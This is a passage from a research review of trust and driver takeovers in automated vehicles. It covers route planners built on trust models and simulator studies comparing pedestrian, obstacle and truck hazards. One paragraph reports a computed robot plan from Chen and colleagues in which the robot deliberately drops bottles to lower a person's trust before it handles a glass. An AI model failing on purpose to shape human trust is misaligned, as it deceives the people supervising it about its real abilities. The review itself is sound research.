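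5. The planner repeats this for each following stretch up to the destination, adds up the points, and keeps the route with the highest total.

The software, an algorithm called SARSOP, saves work by examining only those trust probabilities that good routes can actually lead to.

With the trust-based formula, the best route met the truck first and the pedestrian last. With the invented coefficients from above, a driver with a trust of 4 leaves the car in control at the pedestrian 44% of the time, for an average of 1.3 points. If she passes the truck and the obstacle first and arrives with a trust of 5, she does so 69% of the time, for an average of 2.1 points. Meeting the truck at a trust of 4 instead of 5 lowers the average by only 0.02 points, because trust barely changes the chance of a takeover there. The planner therefore starts with the incidents where trust matters least, while trust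 is still low.

With the trust-free formula, the software returned the pedestrian-first route. But that formula gives an incident the same expected points wherever it comes on the trip, the two routes consist of the same four types of stretch, and Sheng and colleagues counted early and late points equally. The pedestrian-first and truck-first routes must therefore have identical totals, and something incidental, such as the order of the search, must have decided between them. The simulator experiment still compared two orders, but the trust-free formula did not score either one higher. If the software had returned the truck-first route instead, both models would have produced the same route and there would have been nothing to compare.

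The table-clearing study supports the same strategy with many more people. Chen and colleagues compared a robot that planned around trust, clearing the bottles first and the glass last, with one that ignored trust and started with the glass. Among 201 online participants, those with the trust-based robot stepped in 54% less often at the can and 31% less often at the glass. Average trust over the whole task hardly differed between the groups, so the gain came from when the robot handled the risky objects.

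Fewer takeovers are an improvement only if the machine can do the job. The car planner is built on the assumption that the car handles every incident, so each takeover loses points and higher trust never lowers the score. Chen and colleagues also computed the best plan for a robot that dropped the glass 90% of the time and could fail on purpose. The robot moved the can first to gauge how much the person trusted it. If she let it continue, it deliberately dropped bottles to lower her trust, so that she would step in before it reached for the glass. In simulated runs this plan averaged −1.36 points, against −1.65 for a plan that maximized trust. A car planner that allowed for failures would likewise sometimes score better with a wary driver, especially just before a pedestrian the car might fail to detect.

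### Trust against distance and energy

In their 2022 article, Sheng and colleagues added an analysis of the trade-offs between trust and a route's points score, distance and energy use. They measured trust either as an average over the trip or at the destination. They assumed that manual driving uses 1.25 times as much energy as automated driving, so taking over less also saves energy.

No route was best on both measures, so the researchers computed the Pareto-optimal routes, which can't improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. They gave the two measures weights that add up to 1, found the best route, and repeated this with the weights shifted by 0.01 each time. They ran the analysis with PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, and Sheng and colleagues published the model files.

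Putting all the weight on distance gave the shortest route, A-C-E-I-K. Putting it all on trust at the destination gave the longer A-D-F-H-K, and equal weights gave A-B-E-I-K. The trust-only route differed from A-D-G-J-K, the truck-first route from the simulator, because the simulator route maximized points. A-D-F-H-K ends with the oncoming truck, while A-D-G-J-K ends with the pedestrian.

The map measures distance in units of ten miles. If the planner does too, the equal weights treat one point of trust as worth ten miles of driving, which few drivers would accept. No one drove these routes, so the analysis shows what the fitted equations imply but not whether drivers would arrive more trusting.

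Yu and colleagues replaced the points with explicit requirements in their study of 21 drivers. The car had to visit three places in order, trust could never fall below 2, and on arrival there had to be at least an even chance that trust was 6 or 7. For two such trips, the equations from the online study gave an 84% and a 73% chance of success. In the simulator, the requirements were met for 18 of the 21 drivers (86%) on the first trip and 17 (81%) on the second. These rates are close to the predictions, but with 21 drivers the first result is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 65% to 95%. Yu and colleagues also judged success using the model's estimates of trust along with the drivers' ratings, so the test partly compared the model with itself.

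Each driver also took the shortest route for both trips. The planned routes met the requirements 85% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the shortest routes. Average trust was 4.60 on the planned routes and 4.39 on the shortest ones, a small difference for a planner designed to raise trust. Yu and colleagues report no significance test for either difference.

Their drivers also didn't always trust the car more after watching it handle the same incident several times. Some said afterwards that they might have trusted it more if they had noticed it braking earlier for pedestrians. The trust equation doesn't account for this, because it treats an early, gentle stop and a late, hard one as the same success.

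## Do other simulator studies find more takeovers in riskier situations?

The ranking of pedestrian, obstacle and truck comes from one team's simulator study of 22 drivers and its online study. Other researchers have mostly raised the risk in different ways, such as bad weather or a shorter gap to the vehicle ahead. In most of their experiments, drivers took over more often when the risk was higher. There is little evidence on whether a pedestrian prompts more takeovers than a blocked lane or a truck, and some of it suggests the opposite.

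### Rain, drifting and half the fee

In the Level 3 study by Ebinger and colleagues, 40 drivers aged 19 to 52 covered the same 33 km of motorway three times. All had held a licence for more than three years and had little or no experience of automated driving. Each drive took about 15 minutes, so the car averaged roughly 130 km/h. Drivers had to use the left lane to pass slower traffic.

The first drive was sunny and the automation worked reliably. In the second, heavy rain cut visibility, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking at four points, and half of each driver's fee was supposedly at stake. Drivers took over 3.32 times on average in the second drive, compared with 1.32 in the first. Their average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 on the seven-point scale, and the share of time they spent looking at the videos fell from 42% to 27%. Differences this large would each occur by chance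 less than one time in a thousand.

The change in takeovers from the first drive to the second varied a lot between drivers. The comparison covers 34 of the 40 drivers, and the published test result (t = 4.93) implies that the change had a standard deviation of about 2.4 takeovers. If the changes followed a bell curve, roughly one driver in five took over no more often in the rain than in the sunshine.

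Ebinger and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell what the drivers were reacting to. The second drive had two more takeovers per driver and added four drifts, so if drivers took over at half the drifts, that alone would account for the whole increase. The study doesn't report where on the road the takeovers happened. Money could also have had a separate effect, since a driver who thinks her pay depends on her driving has a reason to take over however safe the road looks.

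The sunny drive always came first, because collaborating researchers had other questions to answer. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order can only have worked against their result, since people usually trust and use automation more as they get used to it. That is a fair point about trust, but the first drive also gave drivers practice in switching the automation off, which may have made them more willing to do it again. Practice probably can't explain the increase from 1.32 to 3.32, though a second group with the order reversed would have made this certain.

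Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. Taking over more often in the rain was sensible, but it is harder to judge whether the increase was the right size. The researchers describe the drifts as signs that something worse could happen, not as critical events, so it isn't clear that any of the takeovers in the rain prevented anything. Drivers also took over more than once on average in the sunshine, when the car was working reliably.

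### When the car left its lane

The third drive included two real failures. Each time, the car swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, or about 700 metres at 130 km/h. Half of the drivers met both failures within the first 10 km, and the other half after 21 km. The researchers told all the drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, so that the third drive would not feel like a continuation of the second.

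Ebinger and colleagues found that trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.63). They had expected an early failure to reduce trust more, because drivers would not yet understand the car well enough to make sense of the failure.

Trust also came back quickly. Among drivers with early failures, whose car twice left its lane without warning, trust ratings were already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended, and they kept rising over the next two ratings. These drivers watched the road more after the first failure, but by the end of the drive they were watching it no more than at the start.

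These ratings suggest that a route planner like the Virginia one, which had no data on failures, would need to allow for trust falling sharply and then recovering within the same trip. The ratings don't show what happens to takeovers, and Ebinger and colleagues give no takeover counts for the failure drives. They noticed that drivers had to pause the video by hand before or after reacting, which complicated their response.

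### A driving game with four levels of danger

Ajenaghughrure, Sousa and Lamas (2020) compared four levels of risk in *Risk and Trust in artificial intelligence technologies*, while Ebinger and colleagues compared two. Eighteen people played a driving game in which they could leave the driving to the AI or steer with a joystick. As the risk fell, players trusted the car more and left more of the driving to it. According to Ebinger and colleagues, the game's events included ethical dilemmas, burning cars and corpses on the street.

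A trend across four levels is less likely to be the result of one odd scene than a difference between two drives is. But each level combines several factors. The researchers based the levels on the automotive safety integrity levels, which engineers assign based on how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation comes up and how easily a driver could control it. A hazard at the top of this scale is both more harmful and harder to handle, the same mixture the Virginia team used to rank its incidents. The sample of eighteen people is also small, and some may have grabbed the joystick at a burning car because they found that part of the game interesting.

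### Less room in front of the car

A cleaner way to vary risk is to keep the hazard the same and change how close it is. Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring (2022) did this in *Driver-initiated take-overs during critical braking maneuvers in automated driving*, which reports two simulator studies with 100 participants in total. The automated car had to brake hard, and nobody asked the driver to take over. The researchers varied the time headway (the gap to the vehicle ahead, in seconds) and the traction usage (how much of the tyres' available grip the car used). They also manipulated trust by making the automation more or less reliable in an earlier phase.

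Drivers took over more often when the headway was short and when their trust was low. Harder braking changed the takeover likelihood only in combination with headway and trust. The second study corrected possible weaknesses in the first and found the same effects of headway and trust. Among the experiments with driver-initiated takeovers, the two studies give the best evidence that danger affects the decision to take over, because the type of hazard stayed the same.

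*Do you trust me?* (Britten, Johns and colleagues, 2023) reports in its summary that when a vehicle cut in, drivers took over between 15.7% and 25.5% of the time and otherwise left the car to brake by itself. Headways ranged from 0.31 seconds down to 0.05 seconds. At 100 km/h, those would be gaps of about 9 metres and less than 1.5 metres. The takeover rates are lower than one might expect at such short gaps.

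Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, varied the car's driving style. Their 32 participants averaged 23 years old and had scored as either clearly aggressive or clearly defensive on a questionnaire about their own driving. Half of each type rode in an aggressive car and half in a defensive one, making four groups of eight. The aggressive car averaged 52 mph where the limit was 45, while the defensive one kept to the limit. Each drive had eight ordinary scenarios, such as turning at a green light, and four hazards adapted from accident reports involving automated vehicles. Participants could take over at any time by pressing a red button. Neither car would have crashed without a takeover, but the researchers asked participants to keep watching the road.

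One hazard was a slow vehicle ahead that braked. The aggressive car let the time to collision shrink to 2.5 seconds and then braked at about 6 metres per second squared, while the defensive car reacted at 4.5 seconds and braked half as hard. Six of 16 participants took over to slow down in the aggressive car, compared with none of the 16 in the defensive car. If driving style made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur less than 2% of the time.

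At another hazard, a traffic jam, the aggressive car came within about 10 metres and the defensive one stayed about 25 metres away. Five of 16 participants took over from the aggressive car and 3 of 16 from the defensive one, which is no real difference in groups this small. The shorter gap therefore seems to have had little or no effect at the traffic jam, though it seems to have mattered a great deal at the other hazard.

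### Takeovers to go faster

The totals from Ma and Zhang show how badly a takeover count can mislead as a measure of danger.

Defensive drivers took over 3.00 times on average in the aggressive car and once in the defensive car, which fits the idea that risk prompts takeovers. Aggressive drivers, however, took over 2.00 times in the aggressive car and 2.75 times in the defensive one. Many of their takeovers had nothing to do with a hazard. Of the 70 takeovers in the study, 16 were by three aggressive drivers on straight road with nobody in the way, and after 13 of those they drove faster than the car had been going. One of them, in a defensive car, did this nine times.

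Ma and Zhang report that aggressive drivers took over from the defensive car significantly more often than defensive drivers did, but the test value they give, t = 0.94, would normally count as no evidence of a difference. Their finding about defensive drivers, which is the one that concerns perceived danger, has stronger support (t = 2.17, p = 0.03). Those drivers said they took over from the aggressive car because they felt uncomfortable, unsafe or anxious.

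Pedal presses show the same split. In *Assessing Drivers' Trust of Automated Vehicle Driving Styles*, people rode in a car with an aggressive, moderate or conservative style through four types of intersection, with or without a stop sign and crossing traffic. They pressed a pedal whenever they were dissatisfied. They pressed the brake more often and harder when the car drove aggressively, and the accelerator more often and harder when it drove conservatively. Drivers whose own style differed more from the car's also pressed the brake more often, though hardly any harder. These presses recorded dissatisfaction and were not takeovers, but an experiment that counted only how often people intervened would not have separated fear from impatience.

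In the Virginia experiment, by contrast, the takeovers probably had little to do with impatience, since a driver who finds the car too slow has no reason to wait for a pedestrian before taking over.

### Pedestrians against other traffic

Ma and Zhang came close to testing the Virginia ranking. Their hazards included a pedestrian who ran into the road and a vehicle that cut in from the next lane, as well as the braking vehicle and the jam. All 32 participants met all four hazards in a balanced order and were free to take over.

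Ma and Zhang don't say how many people took over at the pedestrian or at the cut-in. They sorted takeovers into those approaching an intersection, those on straight road, those behind slow vehicles, and the rest, which they describe as rare. The running pedestrian most likely belongs in that last group. If so, few drivers took over for the hazard that should have prompted the most takeovers according to the Virginia ranking, while ordinary intersections prompted many takeovers. Both versions of the car braked for the pedestrian at more than 7 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop, so drivers may have had neither the time nor any reason to brake harder. In the Virginia study, an alarm alerted drivers to the pedestrian, which gave them some time to decide.

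*Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?* (Lee, Dong and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence against the ranking. Thirty-six people supervised a Level 2 car through events with pedestrians and events with other traffic. They trusted the car more at the pedestrian events and preferred it to drive more aggressively there. In the Virginia experiment, by contrast, trust fell at the pedestrian incident on both routes.

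The two results could both be right if the pedestrian events differed, since a driver has to respond very differently to a person waiting at a kerb and a person stepping out in front of the car. Lee and colleagues also found that participants with higher trust took over less. This finding compares people rather than events, so it doesn't show that they took over less at pedestrians. Somebody who trusts the car more than other people do may still take over at the one event that worries her. Drivers in the study also took over less often from the version of the car that adapted its style to their trust than from the versions that adapted to their stated preferences or kept a fixed style.

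Two related papers come from overlapping teams that include the Honda Research Institute. Zheng, Akash and colleagues (2022) also tested 36 participants in a simulator, and tried to infer each person's preferred driving style from behavioral and physiological signals. Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, found that trust helped predict takeovers and that the scenario was among the main factors associated with driving style preference. The three papers may well describe some of the same drivers, so their results may not be independent.

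*When Context Dominates* (2026) reports an experiment that compared two hazards: a pedestrian who unexpectedly walked into the road and stopped there, and the scene of a crash. Each participant met both, and the researchers combined each hazard with three levels of a secondary task. But a voice told participants to take control every time, so they did not decide for themselves whether to take over.

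Roche, Becker and Thüring (2022), in *What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control*, used a sound in the same way. Sixty drivers each went through eight lane changes around obstacles, which varied in time to collision and in how much tyre grip they demanded. The drivers rated the objectively more critical lane changes as more critical. This shows that people in a simulator can tell such situations apart within seconds. If the share of takeovers doesn't rise with danger in another experiment, a failure to notice the danger is unlikely to be the reason.

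People's stated preferences also depend on the scene. In *Information vs situation* (2025), 206 people with driving licences looked at computer-generated pictures from the driver's seat and chose the highest level of automation they would accept, from manual driving to Level 3. In one story, another car cut in on a busy highway and the automated car braked hard. In the other, the car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view. The choices varied with the surroundings, the event and how much information the car displayed. Choosing a level from a picture is very different from taking over, and neither story involved a person stepping in front of the car.

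### Drivers who let the car carry on

Britten and colleagues got a nearly null result in a real car on a test track. An experimenter in the back seat simulated Level 3 automation by driving with a second set of controls. Participants, whose average age was 54, first spent about two hours in the car on public roads. Then, on the track, a lead vehicle moved out of the way or braked to reveal a cardboard box in the lane. The participant's car was 78 metres from the box and travelling at about 72 km/h. It either stopped about 9 metres short of the box or steered around it.

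Only 2 of the 34 participants with usable video took over, one in each condition. The 95% interval for the true share is about 2% to 19%, which just overlaps with the lower rates in the simulator studies by Becker and colleagues. Inattention does not fully explain the low rate, because 22 of the 34 were looking at the road ahead just before the car reacted, and 20 of those 22 did not take over. Eleven participants reached for the steering wheel, so some were evidently uneasy.

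Several features of the experiment would have kept the number down. Hitting an empty cardboard box does little harm. The car reacted early and fairly gently, and it had driven without trouble for two hours. The participants also knew that the experimenter behind them could take control if necessary. Because these conditions involved little risk, a rate of 6% is compatible with the view that drivers respond to risk.

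A simulator study by Karakaya and Bengler, which Britten and colleagues cite, is harder to reconcile with the idea that drivers take over more often in riskier situations. More than half of the drivers took over when the car performed a minimal risk maneuver, in which it comes to a safe stop unless the driver steps in. That is at least twice the share for vehicles cutting in at very short headways. A driver whose car is about to stop has a practical reason to take over that has little to do with danger, since she still wants to get where she was going.

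Ebinger and colleagues mention one experiment, which wasn't about driving decisions, where people relied on an automated system's navigation advice no less in riskier situations. They consider the research on risk and reliance inconsistent overall, which seems right for the studies before theirs.

### The experiments side by side

Almost none of these researchers changed only the hazard. The driving game comes closest, because it graded the danger on the road, but it is also the least like real driving. In the other experiments the car's behavior changed too, so drivers who took over may have been reacting to the car. Ma and Zhang kept the hazards the same and changed how the car drove, so their result at the braking vehicle concerns the car's behavior. Becker and colleagues kept the type of hazard the same but varied both the gap and the braking.

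None of the experiments reports takeovers at an oncoming truck, so there is no independent evidence for or against the Virginia result there.

| Study | Automation | Hazard | Did the car's driving vary? | Who started the takeover | Sample | Effect on takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebinger and colleagues | Level 3 | Rain, poor visibility, money at stake | Yes, it drifted in the riskier drive | Driver | 40 (34 for takeovers) | More with higher risk |
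| Ajenaghughrure and colleagues | Driving game | Four levels of danger | Apparently not | Player | 18 | More with higher risk |
| Becker and colleagues | Level 3 | Vehicle cutting in | Yes, in how hard it braked | Driver | 100 in two studies | More at short gaps, no separate effect of braking force |
| Ma and Zhang | Full, but the driver watches the road | Braking vehicle, pedestrian, cut-in, jam | Yes, two styles | Driver | 32 | More from the aggressive car at the braking vehicle, no clear difference at the jam |
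| Lee and colleagues | Level 2 | Pedestrian events and traffic events | Yes, it adapted to the driver | Driver | 36 | No comparison between events, but higher trust at pedestrians |
| Britten and colleagues | Level 3, staged on a test track | Box in the lane | Yes, it braked or swerved | Driver | 34 | No difference, two takeovers in all |
| Roche and colleagues | Level 3 | Obstacle in the lane | Yes, in how sharply it had to swerve | Sound cue | 60 | None to measure, because the cue settled the choice |

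## Is it danger or difficulty that makes drivers take over?

In most of the simulator experiments, drivers took over more often when conditions were riskier, but they may have done so for at least four reasons. They may think a crash would be severe, doubt that the car can cope, be sure they can do better themselves, or see that someone has to brake or steer and do so.

A carmaker that wants fewer needless takeovers would need to know why drivers take over. Drivers who doubt the car might do so less often if it braked earlier or showed what it had detected, but those who are confident in their own driving might take over however well the car drove. If drivers take over because of the harm a crash would cause, they will keep doing so for pedestrians, and perhaps they should.

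### Why the three incidents can't separate the explanations

Sheng and colleagues pointed to difficulty and damage together, and the pedestrian incident scores high on both. Most drivers also feel able to brake for a pedestrian, and somebody has to brake. All four explanations therefore predict many takeovers in the pedestrian incident.

The oncoming truck is more informative because the car only had to keep its lane, yet a head-on crash would be severe for the people in it. In the online study the obstacle was a stopped truck. If both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h, a head-on crash changes the car's speed about twice as much as hitting the same truck when it is parked. Drivers who considered only the severity of a crash should have taken over more at the oncoming truck than at the obstacle, but none of the 22 did.

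The idea that drivers take over when a manoeuvre is needed fits the truck incident, which required none. It doesn't explain why drivers took over more for the pedestrian than for the obstacle, where the car also had to manoeuvre. It also fits poorly with the results from Britten and colleagues' test track, where hardly anyone took over although the car had to stop or swerve. The Virginia takeovers are unlikely to have been reflexes, because only a deliberate press of two buttons counted.

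That leaves the chance of a crash, the harm it would do, and the driver's view of her own driving, probably in some combination.

### When a takeover is worth the effort

A simple rule combines them. A driver takes over if

(chance the car fails − chance she fails) × harm > effort

Both chances are the driver's own estimates, which may be badly wrong. The effort includes pressing the buttons, steering, and stopping whatever she was doing. All the numbers in this table are invented. Harm is measured in units of effort, so the effort is always 1.

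| Hazard | Chance the car fails | Chance the driver fails | Harm | Gain from taking over | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 3% | 1% | 200 | 4 | Take over |
| Obstacle | 3% | 1.5% | 100 | 1.5 | Take over |
| Oncoming truck | 0.1% | 0.1% | 400 | 0 | Leave the car in control |
| Pedestrian in thick fog | 10% | 10% | 200 | 0 | Leave the car in control |
| Empty cardboard box | 3% | 1% | 2 | 0.04 | Leave the car in control |

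In the pedestrian case, the driver's gain from taking over is (0.03 − 0.01) × 200 = 4, which is more than the effort. But she has no reason to take over when a hazard is equally hard for her and the car, however dangerous it is. In the fog, both are ten times as likely to fail as she was in clear weather, and she would do no better than the car.

The rule also explains why some drivers take over at the pedestrian but not at the obstacle. A less confident driver might put her own chance of failing at 2% in both places. Her gain from taking over is 2 at the pedestrian, so she takes over. At the obstacle it is 1, which doesn't exceed the effort, so she leaves the car in control. A group with both kinds of driver would produce the Virginia ranking.

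A more severe hazard can make a driver more or less likely to take over, because the harm multiplies the difference between her chance of failing and the car's. If a driver thinks that the car has a 10% chance of failing in the fog and that she has a 15% chance, and a failure would do 200 units of harm, she expects 10 more units of harm from taking over than from leaving the car in control. If the harm doubles, she expects 20 more. A more severe hazard should therefore make people who trust themselves more than the car take over more, and people who trust the car more than themselves take over less. The explanation based on harm alone predicts more takeovers from everybody.

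Several sets of numbers produce the same ranking. If the harm is 200 at all three incidents, and the driver's chance of failing is 1% at the pedestrian and the obstacle, then lowering the car's chance of failing at the obstacle to 1.75% gives the same gains of 4, 1.5 and 0, with only difficulty differing between the incidents. If the car's chance of failing is instead 2 percentage points higher than the driver's at every incident, the harm has to be 200 at the pedestrian, 75 at the obstacle and no more than 50 at the truck. Harm alone can therefore explain the ranking only if people think a head-on crash with a truck is at most a quarter as bad as hitting a pedestrian. Some may well think so, because the pedestrian never agreed to the risk, but I wouldn't assume it without asking them.

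The rule treats a crash as equally bad whoever was driving, although a driver might feel guiltier about one she caused, or about one she sat and watched. It also ignores the risk of the switch itself, and it can't explain why Ma and Zhang's aggressive drivers took over on an empty road to go faster. With real lives at stake, the harm would be so large that effort would hardly count, so under the rule anyone who thought herself even slightly better than the car should take over at every pedestrian. Effort probably counts for more in a simulator.

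The formula behind the Virginia route planner has no term for the driver's own chance of failing, which amounts to assuming that people handle pedestrians, obstacles and trucks equally well. If some online participants left the car in control because they doubted their own driving, the fitting procedure would have counted that as confidence in the car.

### Trust and self-confidence

The comparison between car and driver comes from research on factory automation. In the doctoral thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurization plant. They could leave each of three controllers on automatic or work it by hand, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

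Lee and Moray proposed that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. If trust is the chance that the machine succeeds and self-confidence is the chance that the person succeeds, then self-confidence minus trust equals the chance that the machine fails minus the chance that the person fails. This difference is the expression in brackets in the takeover rule. The rule also includes harm and effort, which were not needed to describe the plant operators' choice.

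Lee found that a statistical model of trust and self-confidence over time, together with each operator's standing bias for or against automation, explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results. The comparison between trust and self-confidence explains less than this by itself, because the biases account for part of these figures. In a model of this type, the operator's recent behavior usually does too, since somebody who ran a pump by hand a minute ago is likely to be running it by hand now.

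Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found a much weaker link in a laboratory task where people had to identify hostile ships and could switch an automated aid on or off. The difference between trust and self-confidence correlated with use of the aid at 0.32, which accounts for about 10% of the variation. Self-confidence alone correlated almost as strongly (−0.28), and trust alone much more weakly (0.12). If the same holds in cars, researchers who ask drivers only how much they trust the car are leaving out a more useful question, which is how confident drivers are in their own driving.

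Patton also tested difficulty, which earlier studies had found made little difference to whether people switched automation on. In a warehouse task, making a second task harder changed neither people's use of the automation nor their self-confidence. In the ship task, people used the aid more with 15 ships on the screen than with 2, and the difference between their trust and self-confidence also changed. With 28 ships, neither measure differed from the 2-ship version. Difficulty seems to matter when it changes how people compare themselves with the machine, as the rule predicts. None of these tasks involved danger, so they can't show how danger affects people's use of automation.

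People are not very good at judging whether they or the automation would do better. According to Patton's review, de Vries and colleagues found that participants who planned routes badly by hand were no more likely than others to use an automated planner, and other studies found that people overrate themselves most on difficult tasks. So a driver who takes over only when they expect to do better than the car can still take over when the car would have done better.

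Patton cites an experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) in which trust affected how much people relied on automation, but self-confidence did not. Patton suggests that this is because following an automated system's advice is a different decision from switching the system on or off. This seems plausible, and a driver who takes over is deciding to switch the system off.

### Harm and difficulty in 24 traffic scenes

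Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of harm with difficulty in *What Did My Car Say?*. They showed 232 people in the United States (average age 23.6, about three quarters women) short simulated videos of an automated car. The scenes were based on situations that often end in crashes, such as a pedestrian jumping into the road, another driver running a red light, or a flat tyre at high speed. The researchers made 27 scenes but dropped three from the analysis because the car drove imperfectly, for example by speeding.

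The study's main purpose was to test explanations. A voice and a dashboard message told participants what the car was doing and why. Each person watched nine scenes three times, once with a correct explanation, once with a wrong reason, and once with both the action and the reason wrong. The car drove identically each time. After every video, participants chose whether they would rely on the car or take control themselves if the same thing happened in the real world. After the correct version, they also rated the "risk of harm" and the difficulty of driving in that situation from 0 to 10.

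People chose the car only about 37% of the time, even when they had a correct explanation and had just watched it handle the situation properly.

Scenes that people rated as more harmful also tended to be rated as more difficult (correlation 0.69), so Kaufman and colleagues used a model that estimates the effect of each rating while holding the other constant. The share of people who would rely on the car fell by about 7 percentage points for each extra point of harm (p < 0.001) and rose by about 6 for each extra point of difficulty (p < 0.01).

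Kaufman and colleagues' result for difficulty looks like the opposite of what Sheng and colleagues suggested, probably because the two teams mean different things by the word. Sheng and colleagues ranked the incidents by how hard they were for the car. Kaufman and colleagues asked how difficult the driving was without saying for whom, and most people would presumably imagine doing it themselves. Under the rule, drivers gain less from taking over when the situation is harder for them. Kaufman and colleagues explain their result in much the same way, saying that people in very difficult situations aren't confident they could drive better than the car.

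The two effects could easily hide each other. If a scene is one point more harmful and one point more difficult, the model predicts only about 1.4 more takeovers per hundred people. It predicts a large increase only when a hazard is more harmful without being much more difficult for the driver, as with a pedestrian at a crosswalk.

The opposite signs call for some caution because they depend on the few scenes where harm and difficulty diverged. With 24 scenes and ratings that move together, one or two unusual scenes can shift both estimates. If the scene averages were as closely related as the ratings, each estimate's uncertainty would be about 1.4 times as large as if the factors were unrelated. The effect of difficulty in the car's favor also seemed weaker when the car gave the wrong reason for its actions, though this could be due to chance. A weaker effect would make sense, since a car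 that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist gives people a reason to doubt it in hard situations too.

At the end, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much each of seven factors had influenced their decisions. Harm averaged 3.75 and difficulty 3.42, a small but statistically significant difference. The accuracy of the explanations scored higher than either, which is unsurprising because two thirds of them were wrong. One participant wrote that even when the car had done well, "I chose to take control myself in higher risk situations".

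Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people really care about harm, and that difficulty matters because it is a sign of possible harm. Their own estimates don't fit this well, because greater difficulty made people more willing to rely on the car when harm was held constant. If difficulty mattered only as a sign of harm, it should have made no difference. Self-confidence better explains that part of the result.

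"Risk of harm" covers both how likely a crash is and how bad it would be, so the harm rating doesn't isolate severity either. A scene where the car might easily scrape a parked vehicle could score as high as one with a tiny chance of killing someone. The finding that harm matters more than difficulty is good evidence against difficulty for the driver as a reason to take over, but it is little evidence about whether drivers respond to the chance of a crash or to its consequences.

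These were also stated choices, made after participants saw how the scene ended, whereas a driver at a crosswalk has to decide before knowing how it will end. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (Kaufman, 2025) reprints the same study as a thesis chapter, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

### What makes a ride feel risky

Drivers may take over because they perceive risk, and the largest study of what raises perceived risk is *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). It collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 licensed drivers, who watched six-second clips of an automated car on a motorway and rated the most dangerous moment in each from 0 to 10. The clips showed 105 events of four types: a vehicle ahead braking hard, a vehicle merging in front and then braking,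 a vehicle changing lanes towards the car, and the car itself merging into traffic.

In three of the four event types, the researchers varied the gap (5, 15 or 25 metres), the speed (80, 100 or 120 km/h) and how hard the other vehicle braked (2, 5 or 8 metres per second squared). The gap had the largest effect, accounting for 14% to 32% of the variation in ratings that remained after removing what the other factors explained, compared with at most 2.3% for speed and 0.6% for braking. The gap was also the strongest of the varied factors in the lane-change events, though it explained only about 5% there.

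This suggests that people judge risk mainly by how little room there is, and hardly by how bad a crash would be. But speed is a poor measure of severity. The damage in a rear-end crash depends on the difference between the cars' speeds, so two cars at 120 km/h can collide more gently than two at 80. The comparison was also uneven, because the gap varied fivefold and the speed only by half. All the events involved vehicles on a motorway, so the study can't show how perceived risk changes when a pedestrian could be hit.

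In *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, He, Stapel and colleagues report similar results from a smaller simulator experiment. They had 25 people monitor a Level 2 car as other vehicles merged and braked. In the equation they fitted to the ratings, cutting the smallest gap from 25 metres to 5 adds about 4 points of perceived risk on a scale from 0 to 10. Raising the other vehicle's braking from 2 to 8 metres per second squared adds about 1.2.

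Researchers disagree about what this feeling of risk consists of. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) builds on psychologist Ray Fuller's theory that the feeling of risk follows the difficulty of the driving task. The model measures how much the car's velocity would have to change, by braking or steering, to avoid a possible collision, and increases the result with the car's speed because faster crashes are worse.

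He and colleagues did not test the model on the Virginia incidents, but it clearly predicts almost no perceived risk when a car passes a truck that stays in the next lane. A car travelling at 14 metres a second towards a pedestrian in its path has to lose all of that speed, and a car approaching a stopped truck has to do the same or move sideways. A car passing the truck in the next lane doesn't have to change speed or direction, so the only perceived risk is a little for the chance that the truck swerves. The model counts the need for a manoeuvre as difficulty and multiplies it by harm, so when difficulty is close to zero, the harm a collision with the truck would cause adds little to the perceived risk.

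A rival model, by Kolekar and colleagues, defines risk as the probability of a crash times its severity. It also gives a low value at the truck, because a crash there is unlikely. However, Kolekar and colleagues fitted the model to ratings of steering effort. In their experiment, an obstacle appeared suddenly at one of 77 positions ahead of the car, and participants steered around it and then gave a number for how much effort they had needed.

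The 2025 rating study compared the two models on events not used to fit them. The typical error was 1.62 points for the difficulty model and 2.12 for the probability model. A neural network trained on the same data had an error of 0.51, so neither simple theory captures much of what people respond to. The difficulty model's advantage is weak evidence for difficulty over harm, because crash severity hardly varied between the events. The difficulty model also has the same lead author as the comparison.

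While perceived risk was rising, the neural network gave more weight to cues such as closing speed and the braking needed to avoid a crash. At medium risk, these cues made up 58% of its weighting when risk was rising, compared with 43% when it was steady. Drivers usually decide whether to take over while risk is rising, so closing speed may matter more to them than ratings of a whole clip suggest.

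None of the raters could take over. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance during Automated Driving* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) assumes that drivers may switch the automation off once perceived risk passes a threshold, but a passenger who feels uneasy at a 5-metre gap may still think that grabbing the wheel would make things worse. Most simulator drivers likewise left the car to brake when another vehicle cut in very close. The rule could explain this, because at such a gap the driver has too little time to do better than a car that is already braking.

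### An experiment that crosses severity with difficulty

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the severity of a crash without changing how hard it is to avoid, and vice versa. To vary only severity, they could have either a person or an empty cardboard carton of the same height move into the lane at the same point and speed, with the car's braking, the light and the distance also kept the same.

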